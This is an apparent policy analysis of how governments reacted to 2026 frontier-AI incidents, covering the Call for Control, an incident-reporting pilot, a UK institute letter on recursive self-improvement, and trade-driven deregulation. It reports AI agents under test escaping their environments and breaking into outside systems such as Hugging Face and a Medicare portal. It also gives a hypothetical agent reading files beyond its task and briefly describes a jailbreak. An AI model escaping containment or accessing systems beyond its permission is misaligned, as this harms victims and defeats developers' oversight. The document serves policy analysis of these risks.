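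The large states have moved even less. Washington and Beijing agreed on their incident channel at their own summit, and the United States voted against the UN panel's members. Balakrishnan acknowledged that a world in which rules apply was "not something which Singapore can impose on other countries".

Singapore's ministers like to compare AI with aviation, but Singapore has no equivalent for unsafe AI models of the protections it has against unsafe aircraft. Countries without aircraft makers benefit from safe aircraft largely because the 1944 Chicago Convention led to common standards and because national regulators can keep unsafe aircraft out of their airspace.

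Lawrence Wong, Singapore's prime minister, has proposed a pilot that would apply another aviation practice, near-miss reporting, to AI. At an online meeting hosted by Norway and Finland on 28 October 2026, he suggested that interested countries agree on categories of AI incident and exchange reports securely, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026). He noted that governments learn about the safety of frontier models from developers, although users also encounter serious failures.

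This would let small states contribute what their own users learn about AI systems. If a Singaporean bank caught Orrin's agent trying to open files it had no reason to read, a Norwegian bank could learn of it within days, even if no law required a report and Orrin did not disclose it. But a pilot based on users' reports would miss failures inside a laboratory, such as the one that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

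## How governments reacted to the AI incidents of 2026

Wong's proposal for sharing reports of AI failures was one of many official responses to the incidents of summer 2026, when AI agents under test broke into other people's computer systems. Until then, ministers who neglected frontier risk were ignoring predicted harm, but these incidents had actual victims, including a government website in Australia.

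### The incidents and the September warnings

In May OpenAI's models left a test environment and reached the software service RubyGems. In June an OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In July hundreds of OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, and at the end of the month Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered three organisations' systems. Meta also revealed that its models had hacked other organisations during testing, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*.

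Governments were embarrassed mainly because they had to learn of the incidents from the companies or the press. OpenAI took about three months to tell Australia about the Medicare incident. The agents had also escaped during testing, which hardly any country had rules for.

A UK parliamentary committee wrote to ministers about the Hugging Face incident. It asked what reporting requirements applied to such incidents, how confident the government was in developers' own testing before release, and whether voluntary commitments were still enough. The letter also raised a concern about Matt Clifford, who wrote Britain's AI Opportunities Action Plan and had since accepted a global lobbying role.

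Most heads of government said little until September. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, warned publicly that AI could kill the human race by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at Anthropic, put the chance of this above 10%. Within days Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI called for slower development.

Norway and Finland launched the Call for Control thirteen days after Coxon's warning. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, told the newspaper VG that he was responding to concerns from representatives of AI companies, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The signatories cited the break-ins as evidence, but Hugging Face had disclosed the attack more than nine weeks earlier. The timing was probably due more to the executives' warnings and to the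 UN General Assembly, which had brought the leaders to New York.

### What the Call for Control asks for

The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) is less than a page long. Its signatories made three demands:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, "including mandatory pre-deployment testing", and give qualified outside evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
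2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region can get scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. Members of the United Nations should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together "when capability thresholds are crossed".

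The word "mandatory" appears in the demand to companies, but only a government can force an unwilling company to run a test. The signatories did not promise to pass a law requiring tests, so a leader could sign in September and introduce no bill in December without breaking any promise. Carney has so far introduced no bill in Canada, while Albanese announced binding duties for frontier developers seven weeks after signing.

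The promise of expertise for every region probably helped win support from countries such as Kenya and South Africa, which would otherwise have been endorsing tests that only a few rich states can run.

Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Because uranium and plutonium are physical, inspectors can count what states declare and monitor it with cameras and seals. A trained model is a file that a thief can copy, and nobody can tell by inspecting it whether the model can design a virus. Training would be easier to inspect, since a large run needs tens of thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. The United States and the Soviet Union were founding members of the nuclear agency, but neither of today's leading AI powers signed the Call.

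The leaders did not define the thresholds at which states would have to meet. If they had chosen a model's ability to break into a well-defended network without human help, states would already have had to meet, because OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did something close to this in the British institute's Zero Energy simulation, whose results came out on 1 December. They would then have had to argue about whether a simulation with no human defenders counted. Hindustan Times points out that governments would still have to negotiate these details, and that the Call creates neither a new UN agency nor a global testing regime. The leaders also did not ask for a slowdown, although several executives had just done so.

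António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, welcomed the Call the day it launched. The same day, the UN's scientific panel released a brief on AI safety and the risks of losing human control, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). Guterres encouraged AI companies and safety institutes to share their knowledge with the panel.

### Who signed, and when

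Press counts of the signatories differ, and the dates and the method of counting explain most of the difference. The Finnish list of 21 September has 22 names. Two of them, the president and the prime minister, are Finnish, and one is Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. That leaves 20 countries:

- 11 in Europe: Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway and Spain;
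- nine others: Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates.

The Dutch government published the text the next day. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported 21 countries and the Commission as signatories. A country may have joined overnight, but more likely the higher figure includes Finland twice. The Straits Times counted 20 countries and the European Union. It also called Singapore the only Asian country to sign, which is true of East and Southeast Asia but leaves out Kazakhstan and the Gulf states.

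Von der Leyen signed as head of the Commission and could not commit the EU's 27 member states. Only eight of them signed for themselves. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were on neither September list. France's absence is the most surprising, since Macron had told the G7 in June that regulation was imperative. The statement stayed open for endorsement, so France could have signed later, and any account that includes it must refer to a later date.

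All three companies that had disclosed break-ins are American, so the signatories were asking for tests by firms outside their borders. The signatories have some influence, since a government can refuse to buy a model that no independent evaluator has seen, and the EU can restrict sales in a very large market. But the Call does not commit them to using this influence.

The leaders who backed the Call met online on 28 October. The best-documented outcome is Wong's proposal for an incident-reporting pilot.

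### Britain between July and November

Britain did not sign the petition in September. That week Burnham said he wanted to broker a global agreement on AI during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027, which gave him a reason to avoid siding with one group. The British institute had also just lost access to Anthropic's newest model at Washington's request, so the government had a reason not to annoy the Americans. Either motive would explain the decision.

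The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes the Financial Times as saying that AI seemed "largely peripheral" to the UK prime minister when he took office in July. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* reported that in September he acknowledged "risks to national security" when members of the Commons asked about Hubinger's warning. Burnham later admitted that he "had to be persuaded" to put an AI minister in the cabinet.

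In the last week of November an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and state pensions, forced some of its services offline. Burnham said the speed and nature of the attack indicated that the attackers had used AI tools. According to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*, he also said that payments were continuing and that there was no evidence that personal data had been stolen. Investigators had not established who was responsible.

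He told MPs that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined. He gave no totals, so the numbers may have been small. For example, the statement would be true if there were eleven reports in November and ten in the previous six months. Victims may also have become quicker to suspect AI after the summer's news coverage.

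### The institute's letter

On 29 November the heads of Britain's AI Security Institute sent Burnham the four-page *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). Burnham quoted it to the Liaison Committee the next day, before the government published it.

De Zoete and Burnikell were mainly concerned with *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI builds more capable AI without human involvement. Companies already use AI to help build their next models. The two wrote that the prospect of doing this without people "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. They also wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations", and that there is no reliable evidence the techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems.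 They believed AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, but said they "remain highly uncertain".

Published versions of the letter differ by one word. LBC quotes Burnham as reading out that there is evidence "this is an accelerating development", while the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, has "this is accelerating development". LBC's wording means only that the practice is spreading quickly, whereas Byrne's means that AI is speeding up AI development, which is the step that matters for losing control. Byrne, one of the MPs who questioned Burnham, published the longer text, and his version makes better sense in context.

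The institute's published measurements give this some support. The length of cyber tasks that AI could complete by itself had been doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it was doubling in under five, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. But a model can improve quickly at hacking without being able to run AI research.

Burnham stated the institute's judgment more firmly than the institute had. The institute wrote that AI could outrun control but that this was highly uncertain, while the prime minister said the world was "approaching a dangerous tipping point". Politicians often have to simplify advice, and he did read the hedge aloud. He also used the pensions attack and the letter to make one case, though they concern different dangers. People using AI tools apparently attacked the ministry, while the institute mainly worried about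 AI that people cannot control. Keeping a model under human control does not stop someone from using it for a crime.

### The Manchester Compact

Burnham proposed four guardrails for the G20, which 10 Downing Street set out on 30 November:

- AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers should tell governments and the public about the risks and report incidents quickly.
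- Independent experts should be able to check that developers are managing those risks.
- The public should be confident that AI is a force for good, serves science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

He hopes G20 members will agree to these principles, to be called the Manchester Compact, at the leaders' summit in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027. The institute is due to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the G20 meets in Miami in December 2026.

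The guardrails cover loss of control more directly than any summit text since Seoul. They are weaker than the Call for Control because Burnham proposed neither testing before release nor capability thresholds. Independent experts could satisfy his third guardrail by examining a model already on sale. He also did not propose a new international institution. Amodei, whose company Burnham had just consulted, wanted more. In November Amodei published principles for legislation that included risk assessments, audits, independent evaluators and measures to manage the pace of frontier development, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

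Governments might agree more easily on milder terms. Xi and Trump had both accepted human involvement in military decisions less than two weeks earlier, and a general statement that people should control AI would require little of either. Letting foreign experts check what American or Chinese laboratories are doing would require much more. If the G20 signs the first guardrail and drops the third, the compact will resemble the summit texts of 2025 and early 2026, except for a better statement on human control.

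If the length of the hacking tasks that AI can complete alone keeps doubling every five months, those tasks will be about five times as long when the leaders meet in Manchester as they were when Burnham spoke.

At home he announced an AI cabinet committee, which he will chair, and offered the institute's expertise to other countries. He ordered an investigation into the pensions attack and a review of every department's cyber defences, and the government is due to publish a National Cyber Action Plan on 9 December. The government will also amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to require ministers to review whether it should cover government services. The current draft therefore does not clearly protect the ministry whose services had just gone offline.

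Critics have complained that the government reacted late and asked little of companies. The journalist Tom Ough, quoted in The Week, wrote that it had taken an attack and a letter to get Burnham "truly exercised" about AI. Stuart Harvey, who runs the data company Datactics, told ITPro that Britain should consider making transparency a condition of operating in the country. Britain could do this without the G20's permission, but companies that did not value the British market enough to comply could leave British users and the institute without their models.

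### The Dublin meeting

On 13 November the leaders of the EU's 27 member states met in Dublin for their first summit on AI. The European Council's *Informal meeting of heads of state or government* (2026) lists two subjects, AI and support for Ukraine. Nobody expected major decisions, according to an AFP report in Boursorama (2026).

The leaders heard from two guests with different messages. Arthur Mensch, who runs the French AI developer Mistral, told them that Europe had the technology and talent to lead and now needed speed, funding and close coordination. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, left Google in 2023 and has since warned of profound risks to humanity.

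The leaders' public remarks were closer to Mensch's message. Von der Leyen called for faster use of AI, and António Costa, who chairs the leaders' meetings, wanted to maximise its opportunities and control its risks. Macron urged Europe to invest more, decide faster and give its own companies their "first big contracts". Von der Leyen said she would propose new funding for Europe's "technological sovereignty" at the next summit, later that month, and that "at least" €500 billion of investment was needed.

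That figure was an estimate of what was needed, and no government had yet agreed to pay any of it. Still, the leaders' investment figure was more specific than the "adequate resources" that lawmakers had promised the AI Office when they amended the AI Act that summer.

Estonia and Finland, which had both signed the Call for Control, made the most specific request on risk when they asked the Union to set up a common arrangement for responding to serious AI incidents. The AI Act already requires companies to report such incidents, but reporting does not block an agent that is moving between networks in several countries. A shared plan could settle in advance who warns other likely targets and who contacts the developer. Kristen Michal, the Estonian prime minister, wanted both an incident plan and more AI. He told AFP that Europe must invest in new technology and not shrink from it.

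An informal meeting is unlikely to produce law, and the EU already had the rules that other governments were still discussing. The leaders emphasized money because that was what they wanted to add. This would be a sign of retreat only if they had also asked the Commission to be lenient with frontier developers, and the reported remarks contain no such request.

### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November, the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. The partners were Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). All of them take part in Pax Silica.

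The signatories promised to act together against economic coercion and supply chain disruptions. They also promised to cooperate on stopping the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology and on protecting the ports, energy systems and computer networks that the supply chains rely on. Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) adds that they will set up working groups on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains and security.

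"Security" in this declaration mostly means protecting AI technology from other people. This overlaps with frontier safety in one way: preventing the theft of model weights also keeps dangerous models away from criminals, and the EU's code of practice includes the same protection. But the published terms don't cover testing models or agents that escape from their own developers, so a declaration like this one would not have helped Hugging Face had it been in force in July.

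Only three of the nine partners, Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, had signed the Call for Control in September. Their leaders evidently saw no conflict between asking for mandatory tests and joining an American supply agreement eight weeks later. The other six, including Britain and Japan, signed only the American agreement. The Financial Times, citing Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of Pax Silica, reported that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign that agreement a week later. All but Sweden had signed the Call for Control.

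China's foreign ministry criticised "closed, exclusive" groupings in response. The incident channel between Washington and Beijing was not yet operating in mid-November, according to VOA.

### What governments did besides signing

The table covers July to early December 2026. It counts only laws that deal with frontier risk, and a dash means no new figure for frontier safety is known.

| Government | Statement signed | Money committed | Law proposed | Law passed |
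|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | San Francisco Declaration | £120m for the AI Security Institute; £40m for a unit on rogue agents | Amendment to the cyber bill; no frontier bill | None |
| European Union | Call for Control (Commission) | – | None | None, but powers to fine under the 2024 AI Act began in August |
| Australia | Both | – | Duties for frontier developers; bill not published | None |
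| Canada | Call for Control | C$150m for LawZero, which works on safe AI | None | None |
| Japan | San Francisco Declaration | – | Outline of a revised AI law, with penalties | None |
| South Korea | San Francisco Declaration | – | Members' bills to amend the AI Basic Act | None |
| Singapore | Both | – | None; a minister has raised the idea | None |
| United States | San Francisco Declaration | – | Bills on incident reporting, stalled in Congress | None |
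| China | Neither | – | Draft mandatory standard for AI agents | None |

The last column is weak evidence of inaction, because most parliaments need more than five months to write and pass a law on a difficult subject, and a rushed bill might define frontier models badly. The column before it is more informative, and it shows differences between governments. Australia and Japan have each announced binding duties, with penalties, for the developers of advanced models, and neither had such plans at the start of the year. Members of South Korea's parliament introduced some of their bills before the attack on Hugging Face, so those bills were not a response to it.

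The connection between incident and policy is clearest in Australia, where the duties ministers set out in November match the failures at Medicare. But Albanese had already promised mandatory standards in July, so the breach affected the content of the rules more than the decision to make them.

Canada signed the Call for Control but plans no testing law of its own. Britain declined to sign in September, then committed more new money to frontier testing than any other government in the table. Britain's institute still depends on companies agreeing to be tested, though ministers might reasonably say that the money is worth more than a signature.

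The European Union needed no new law to act, because the Commission could already demand information from OpenAI and Anthropic.

Suppose that in mid-December Orrin, the fictional developer from the earlier examples, is testing a new agent, and a configuration mistake lets it into hospital computers in Tallinn, Leeds and Brisbane. In Estonia, the AI Office could demand a report from Orrin and fine it for staying silent, unless Orrin persuaded a court that the AI Act does not cover a model still in testing. Europe would have no common plan for the first few hours. In Britain, the hospital might have to report the attack, but it might not know whose agent was responsible, and no law aimed at frontier developers would require Orrin to say so. Australia's planned reporting duty would not yet apply. Officials in Leeds and Brisbane would probably learn the agent's origin when Orrin decided to tell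 them, which is how Australia learned about the Medicare incident.

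## Why allied governments moved towards competitiveness

A year before the Call for Control, many of the governments that signed it were talking mainly about growth, and some had dropped plans for binding rules. The four common explanations for that shift are American pressure, fear of falling behind, company lobbying, and changes of government or minister at home. More than one can apply to the same country.

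Political scientists often explain how policies spread between countries using four mechanisms, which Beth Simmons, Frank Dobbin and Geoffrey Garrett set out in 2006: coercion, competition, learning from other countries' results, and emulation of admired countries. Coercion produces accommodation, and learning and emulation produce copying. Competition is harder to classify. A government that cuts rules because American companies are ahead is reacting to the United States, but it would react the same way whoever was president.

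*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes how competition becomes an argument against safety rules. Under this argument, which Abiri calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", a country must give up oversight to win the AI race. He thinks this is a bad bargain because leads in AI don't last, and notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. His article is a legal argument centred on those two countries. It suggests a plausible motive for allied governments but doesn't test whether they acted on it.

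### American pressure

On 21 February 2025, ten days after Vance's speech in Paris, Trump signed a memorandum telling officials to consider tariffs against countries whose digital taxes, fines or regulations burdened American companies. On 27 June, he broke off trade talks with Canada over a tax it was about to collect on the digital revenue of large technology companies. Canada cancelled the tax two days later, and the talks resumed.

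Concessions to foreign pressure are rarely this well documented. Trump made a public demand, backed it with a threat and got what he wanted within a weekend. There is no similar record for Canada's AI bill, which had died almost six months earlier.

The clearest evidence of American pressure on frontier rules comes from Brussels. In April 2025 Bloomberg reported that the American mission to the European Union had written to the Commission to object to the draft code of practice for general-purpose models. The Commission still published the code in July, including its chapter on safety and security. Later that month the Union accepted a 15% American tariff on most of its exports. In a joint statement in August, the two sides promised to address "unjustified digital trade barriers". They mentioned fees for using telecoms networks there, but not the AI Act. Four days later Trump threatened new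 tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries with digital taxes or rules he considered discriminatory.

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus three months after the joint statement. Shortly before the proposal, the Financial Times reported that the Commission planned to pause parts of the AI Act under pressure from large technology companies and the American government. The Commission's stated reason was that technical standards were late, which was true. The timing is consistent with American pressure, but also with the late standards being the whole reason.

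In the autumn of 2025, Britain, Japan and South Korea each signed a "Technology Prosperity Deal" with the United States, a non-binding memorandum on cooperation in AI and other technologies that favours policies friendly to innovation. The British deal also supports joint work between the two countries' testing centres. In a separate trade agreement that November, South Korea promised not to discriminate against American companies in its digital rules, including those on network fees and platforms. South Korea's AI Basic Act, which applies to OpenAI and Google, took effect two months later.

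American officials suspended work on the British deal in December, reportedly over food standards and Britain's digital services tax. Britain had kept that tax despite the tariff threats but had shelved its modest AI bill. The tax raises roughly £800 million a year, mostly from American companies, so ministers would more naturally have given it up if tariffs had been their main worry.

### Fear of falling behind

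Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and European Central Bank president, published *The Future of European Competitiveness* in September 2024. Commission president Ursula von der Leyen had asked him for the report a year earlier, according to the European Commission's *The future of European competitiveness*, so the work began before the Bletchley summit.

Draghi traced most of Europe's productivity problem to the main computing and communications industries. Outside them, European productivity had grown almost as fast as American productivity between 2000 and 2019. AI threatened to widen the gap, because American start-ups were attracting 61% of the world's funding for AI start-ups and EU start-ups 6%. Of the 147 European start-ups founded between 2008 and 2021 that came to be worth more than $1 billion, 40 had moved their headquarters abroad, nearly all of them to the United States.

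Regulation was one of several causes he named. He counted about 100 EU technology laws and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks, and argued that only large companies, often foreign ones, could afford to comply. His example was the AI Act's compute threshold, but lawmakers kept it when they amended the Act in 2026.

In a September 2025 speech, Draghi called the Act "a source of uncertainty" and asked for a pause on its rules for high-risk uses (Kroet and Genovese, 2025). He said the first rules had caused no major complications. Two months later the Commission proposed to delay the high-risk rules and leave the frontier duties in place, which was closer to his speech than to his report.

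The Commission had turned Draghi's report into a programme, the Competitiveness Compass, on 29 January 2025. The report directly inspired 90% of the Compass's main initiatives, according to the European Commission's *High-level conference on competitiveness*. In the Compass, officials warned of "great power rivalry, competition for technological supremacy, and a scramble for control over resources", as quoted in the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2025)30* (2025). These documents are good evidence of what the Commission feared, but weaker evidence that the fear caused any particular amendment, since an official who wanted fewer rules for another reason would also have quoted Draghi.

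Other governments expressed the same fear by setting targets. Britain's Labour government wanted the fastest sustained growth in the G7. When it launched its AI plan in January 2025, it cited an International Monetary Fund estimate that AI could raise British productivity by up to 1.5 percentage points a year, worth an average of £47 billion a year over a decade. South Korea aimed to be among the top three countries in AI, and Australia's Productivity Commission advised pausing the guardrails after ministers asked it how to raise growth.

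### Companies, investment and access

Companies were lobbying against frontier rules well before Trump returned to office. In November 2023, while Biden was president, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for general-purpose models in the final negotiations on the AI Act and proposed codes of conduct instead. Mistral had lobbied for that position with help from its adviser Cédric O, a former French digital minister. The three governments lost, but they represented the EU's three largest economies.

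Draghi's report gave lobbyists an opportunity to influence EU policy. Within weeks, the Washington think tank ITIF's *Draghi’s Competitiveness Report Shows Why the EU Needs a Pro-Innovation Approach* (2024) urged the Union to rescind the AI Act and replace it with narrow rules. It noted that Meta had withheld its latest model from the EU and that Scale AI had chosen London as a base. A month later, *Redirecting Europe’s AI Industrial Policy* (2024), from the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry, warned that interest groups were positioning themselves to shape the Union's new industrial policy.

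In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, Mistral and the chip-equipment maker ASML, asked for a two-year pause in the AI Act. The European Commission refused the next day, but the companies later got much of what they wanted on high-risk systems.

Industry's figures do not always support its case. A paper on the website of eco, the German internet industry association, calls for competitiveness to be a guiding principle of digital policy. It reports that between 2020 and 2025 the United States put 34% of its €1.33 trillion in venture capital into AI, or about €452 billion, while the European Union put in 18% of €252 billion, or about €45 billion. At the American rate of 34%, the European Union would have invested about €86 billion, still less than a fifth of the American sum. Most of the difference comes from Europe having far less venture capital overall,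 and the AI Act, which became law in 2024, cannot have caused that.

Governments also stood to gain investment and technology from companies. On 14 February 2025, the day Peter Kyle renamed the British institute, his department announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services. It made one with OpenAI that July. In September, during Trump's state visit, American technology companies promised £31 billion of investment in Britain. The institute also needed AI developers' goodwill to get early access to their models.

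Lobbying cannot be the whole explanation, because companies lobbied almost everywhere and got different results. They also did not all want the same thing. Anthropic and Google, for example, made different requests to Japan.

### New governments and new ministers

Some policies changed when the responsible ministers changed. François-Philippe Champagne had sponsored Canada's AI bill, but Evan Solomon, who took over responsibility for AI in May 2025, had no such commitment to it. In Australia, where the prime minister and governing party stayed the same, Ed Husic lost his cabinet post the same month in a dispute between Labor Party factions. His successor, Tim Ayres, moved towards relying on existing law, while Husic went on arguing for an AI act from the back benches.

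In other countries, AI policy changed little under new leaders or ministers. In South Korea, Lee Jae-myung replaced a president from the rival party but kept the AI Basic Act. In Britain, Kyle, Kendall and Narayan have each been responsible for AI policy, and none has introduced the AI bill that Labour promised in 2024.

### What the dates show

The table lists the main moves in order. The last column shows only whether the American retreat could have influenced each move, not whether it did.

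| Date | Move | Room for American influence |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Commission asks Draghi for his report | None |
| November 2023 | France, Germany and Italy oppose binding rules for general-purpose models | None |
| Summer 2024 | Britain commissions its AI action plan | None |
| September 2024 | Draghi publishes his report | None |
| December 2024 | Britain misses its first date for an AI bill | Some, after Trump's election |
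| 6 January 2025 | Canada's AI bill lapses | Indirect at most |
| 13 January 2025 | Britain publishes its action plan | Little |
| **20 January 2025** | **Trump takes office and cancels Biden's order** | |
| 29 January 2025 | Commission presents the Competitiveness Compass | Little |
| 11 February 2025 | Commission announces the end of the AI liability proposal | Little |
| 14 February 2025 | Britain renames its institute | Considerable |
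| June 2025 | Solomon signals lighter regulation; Britain postpones its bill again | Considerable |
| November 2025 | Commission proposes the Digital Omnibus | Some |
| December 2025 | Australia drops its mandatory guardrails | Some |

Trump indirectly helped to end Canada's AI bill, though neither he nor anyone around Trudeau seems to have been thinking about AI. Trudeau announced his resignation three weeks after his finance minister, Chrystia Freeland, quit, partly over how to prepare for the tariffs Trump was threatening.

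Before 20 January 2025, allied governments mostly changed what they emphasised, and most decisions to remove or delay rules came afterwards. This sequence is consistent with Washington's influence, but also with Draghi's, because strategies normally come before the laws that carry them out. The dates rule out only the claim that allied governments learned to talk about competitiveness from Trump.

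### Who kept binding rules

If trade pressure had decided policy, governments whose economies export more to the United States should have given up more. The export figures are approximate shares of each economy's goods exports in 2024, and those for the European Union exclude trade between its members.

| Government | Goods exports going to the US | Frontier rules in January 2025 | What it did in 2025 |
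|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Over 70% | Bill had just lapsed | Did not revive it |
| European Union | 21% | Law adopted | Kept the frontier duties |
| Japan | 20% | None planned | Passed a law without duties to test models |
| South Korea | 19% | Law passed | Kept the duties, postponed fines |
| United Kingdom | 16% | Bill promised but unpublished | Postponed the bill |
| Australia | 5% | Proposals paper | Set the proposals aside |

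Canada fits the prediction that governments dependent on exports to the United States would give up their AI rules. Australia, which sells the United States very little, also gave up its rules, while South Korea and the European Union kept theirs. Defence is another source of American influence, and Australia relies on its alliance with the United States. But South Korea, which hosts tens of thousands of American troops, kept its law.

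The state of the law in January 2025 predicts the outcomes much better. Both governments that had already passed binding duties kept them, and all three that had only a plan dropped it. This is probably because repealing a law takes a vote, and in the European Union it takes the agreement of Parliament and most member states, whereas a minister can abandon an unpublished bill by doing nothing. The same difference limits what the comparison can prove, because pressure from any source, whether Washington, companies or a finance ministry, would have done more damage to unfinished plans than to existing laws.

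The Omnibus looks more like an attempt to help European industry, as Draghi had urged, than a concession to Vance. The high-risk rules that the Union delayed apply to thousands of firms, many of them European makers of medical devices, recruitment software and machinery. The frontier duties it kept apply to perhaps a dozen developers, nearly all American or Chinese, with Mistral the main exception. If the Commission had been acting chiefly to please Washington, it would have started with relief for OpenAI and Google. However, American companies also sell high-risk software in Europe, so the Omnibus helped some of them too, and Washington complained more about other digital laws than about the AI Act.

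### The suspension of June 2026

Until the summer of 2026, most allied governments treated their reliance on American models as a future risk. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using two of its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, so the company switched the models off for everyone, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

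Fable 5, the public version with extra safeguards, had been on sale for only a few days. About 50 organisations could use Mythos 5, the less restricted version. American export controls had previously covered the chips and tools behind AI, not foreigners' access to AI itself, according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*.

Anthropic believed the government had learned of a *jailbreak*, a way to get round a model's safeguards. It said the method amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular piece of software and fix its flaws, and revealed only minor weaknesses that other public models could also find. The company said governments should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law. More than 80 cybersecurity leaders signed an open letter supporting Anthropic, according to Computer Weekly's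 *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls*.

In late June the US government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again, while foreigners still had no access. On 30 June, 18 days after the order, Anthropic announced that the government had relaxed the controls. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that officials had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Anthropic promised to give federal authorities its future frontier models before release.

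The order did not distinguish between allies. Britain's institute had helped to test Fable's safeguards before the launch, but British users lost the model along with everyone else. The European Union had binding rules, Canada had dropped its bill and Britain had never introduced one, yet all three had the same access for those 18 days. Governments that had avoided regulation to stay on good terms with Washington were treated no better than those that had regulated.

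On 13 June the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that the suspension showed both Europe's need for technological sovereignty and the importance of its existing laws on cybersecurity and AI, according to El Periódico's *La Comisión Europea reivindica la "soberanía tecnológica" tras la orden de EEUU* (2026). Two days later Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, called Europe "an economic opportunity, not a security risk" (quoted in German in News.at's *EU-Kommission kritisiert US-Sperre für KI-Modelle*, 2026).

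Canadian prime minister Mark Carney used the U.S. restrictions on AI to argue for more suppliers. He said that nobody had done anything wrong, but that "it is never a good idea to have one option" (Los Angeles Times, *Canada’s Mark Carney says U.S. AI restrictions underscore risks of dependence*, 2026). He linked the restrictions to his goal of doubling Canada's exports to countries other than the United States within ten years. He also compared the episode with the 2008 financial crisis, when many institutions had depended on one another without allowing for it (Dayanc, *Canadian premier warns AI export ban shows risks of reliance*, 2026). In the House of Lords, Baroness Kidron asked whether dependence on American companies in health, education and security was a critical weakness. Baroness Lloyd, answering for the government, spoke of building "technologies that no one else can do without".

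European researchers quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* saw the suspension as a warning but disagreed about how to respond. Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich wanted an "Airbus moment", with joint investment in models, chips and energy-efficient computing. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe could not build competitors to Mythos or Fable. He proposed securing access through contracts tied to investment in data centres and backed by credible trade threats. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen said Mistral had fallen far behind and Europe lacked the large data centres and power generation to catch up.

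The cost supports Röttger's position. The Union plans seven AI gigafactories for about €30 billion, or a little over €4 billion each, according to The Brussels Times. Draghi's report cites an estimate that training a single frontier model could cost $10 billion by 2030. But a contract helps only if the supplier is free to honour it, and in June Anthropic could not legally serve some customers it had under contract. Sharinee Jagtiani of the German Marshall Fund, a research organisation focused on US-European relations, recommended "managed interdependence", which means accepting the dependence and reducing the damage a cut-off could do.

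The dilemma predated the suspension. In January, *Charting a European path to competitiveness* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, weighed wider use of technology in Europe, including foreign technology, against the political risk of relying on foreign suppliers. In early June, before the order, the Commission presented its laws to support European cloud companies and secure the supply of chips. The suspension strengthened the case for these plans but did not cause them. It might have had more effect in Australia, where Albanese announced mandatory standards a month later, but the timing is the only public evidence of a link.

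Ministers can cite the need for national AI capacity either to exempt domestic developers from rules until they catch up or to insist on inspecting foreign models that their country cannot do without. Before June, the first argument was much more common. Regnier's remark was an early example of the second, and Albanese soon made a similar case.

### What the autumn of 2026 showed

The turn towards controls that autumn is the best available test of the four explanations, because American policy had not shifted the same way. Trump still rejected global controls, and the White House accord, which came eight days after the Call for Control, was voluntary.

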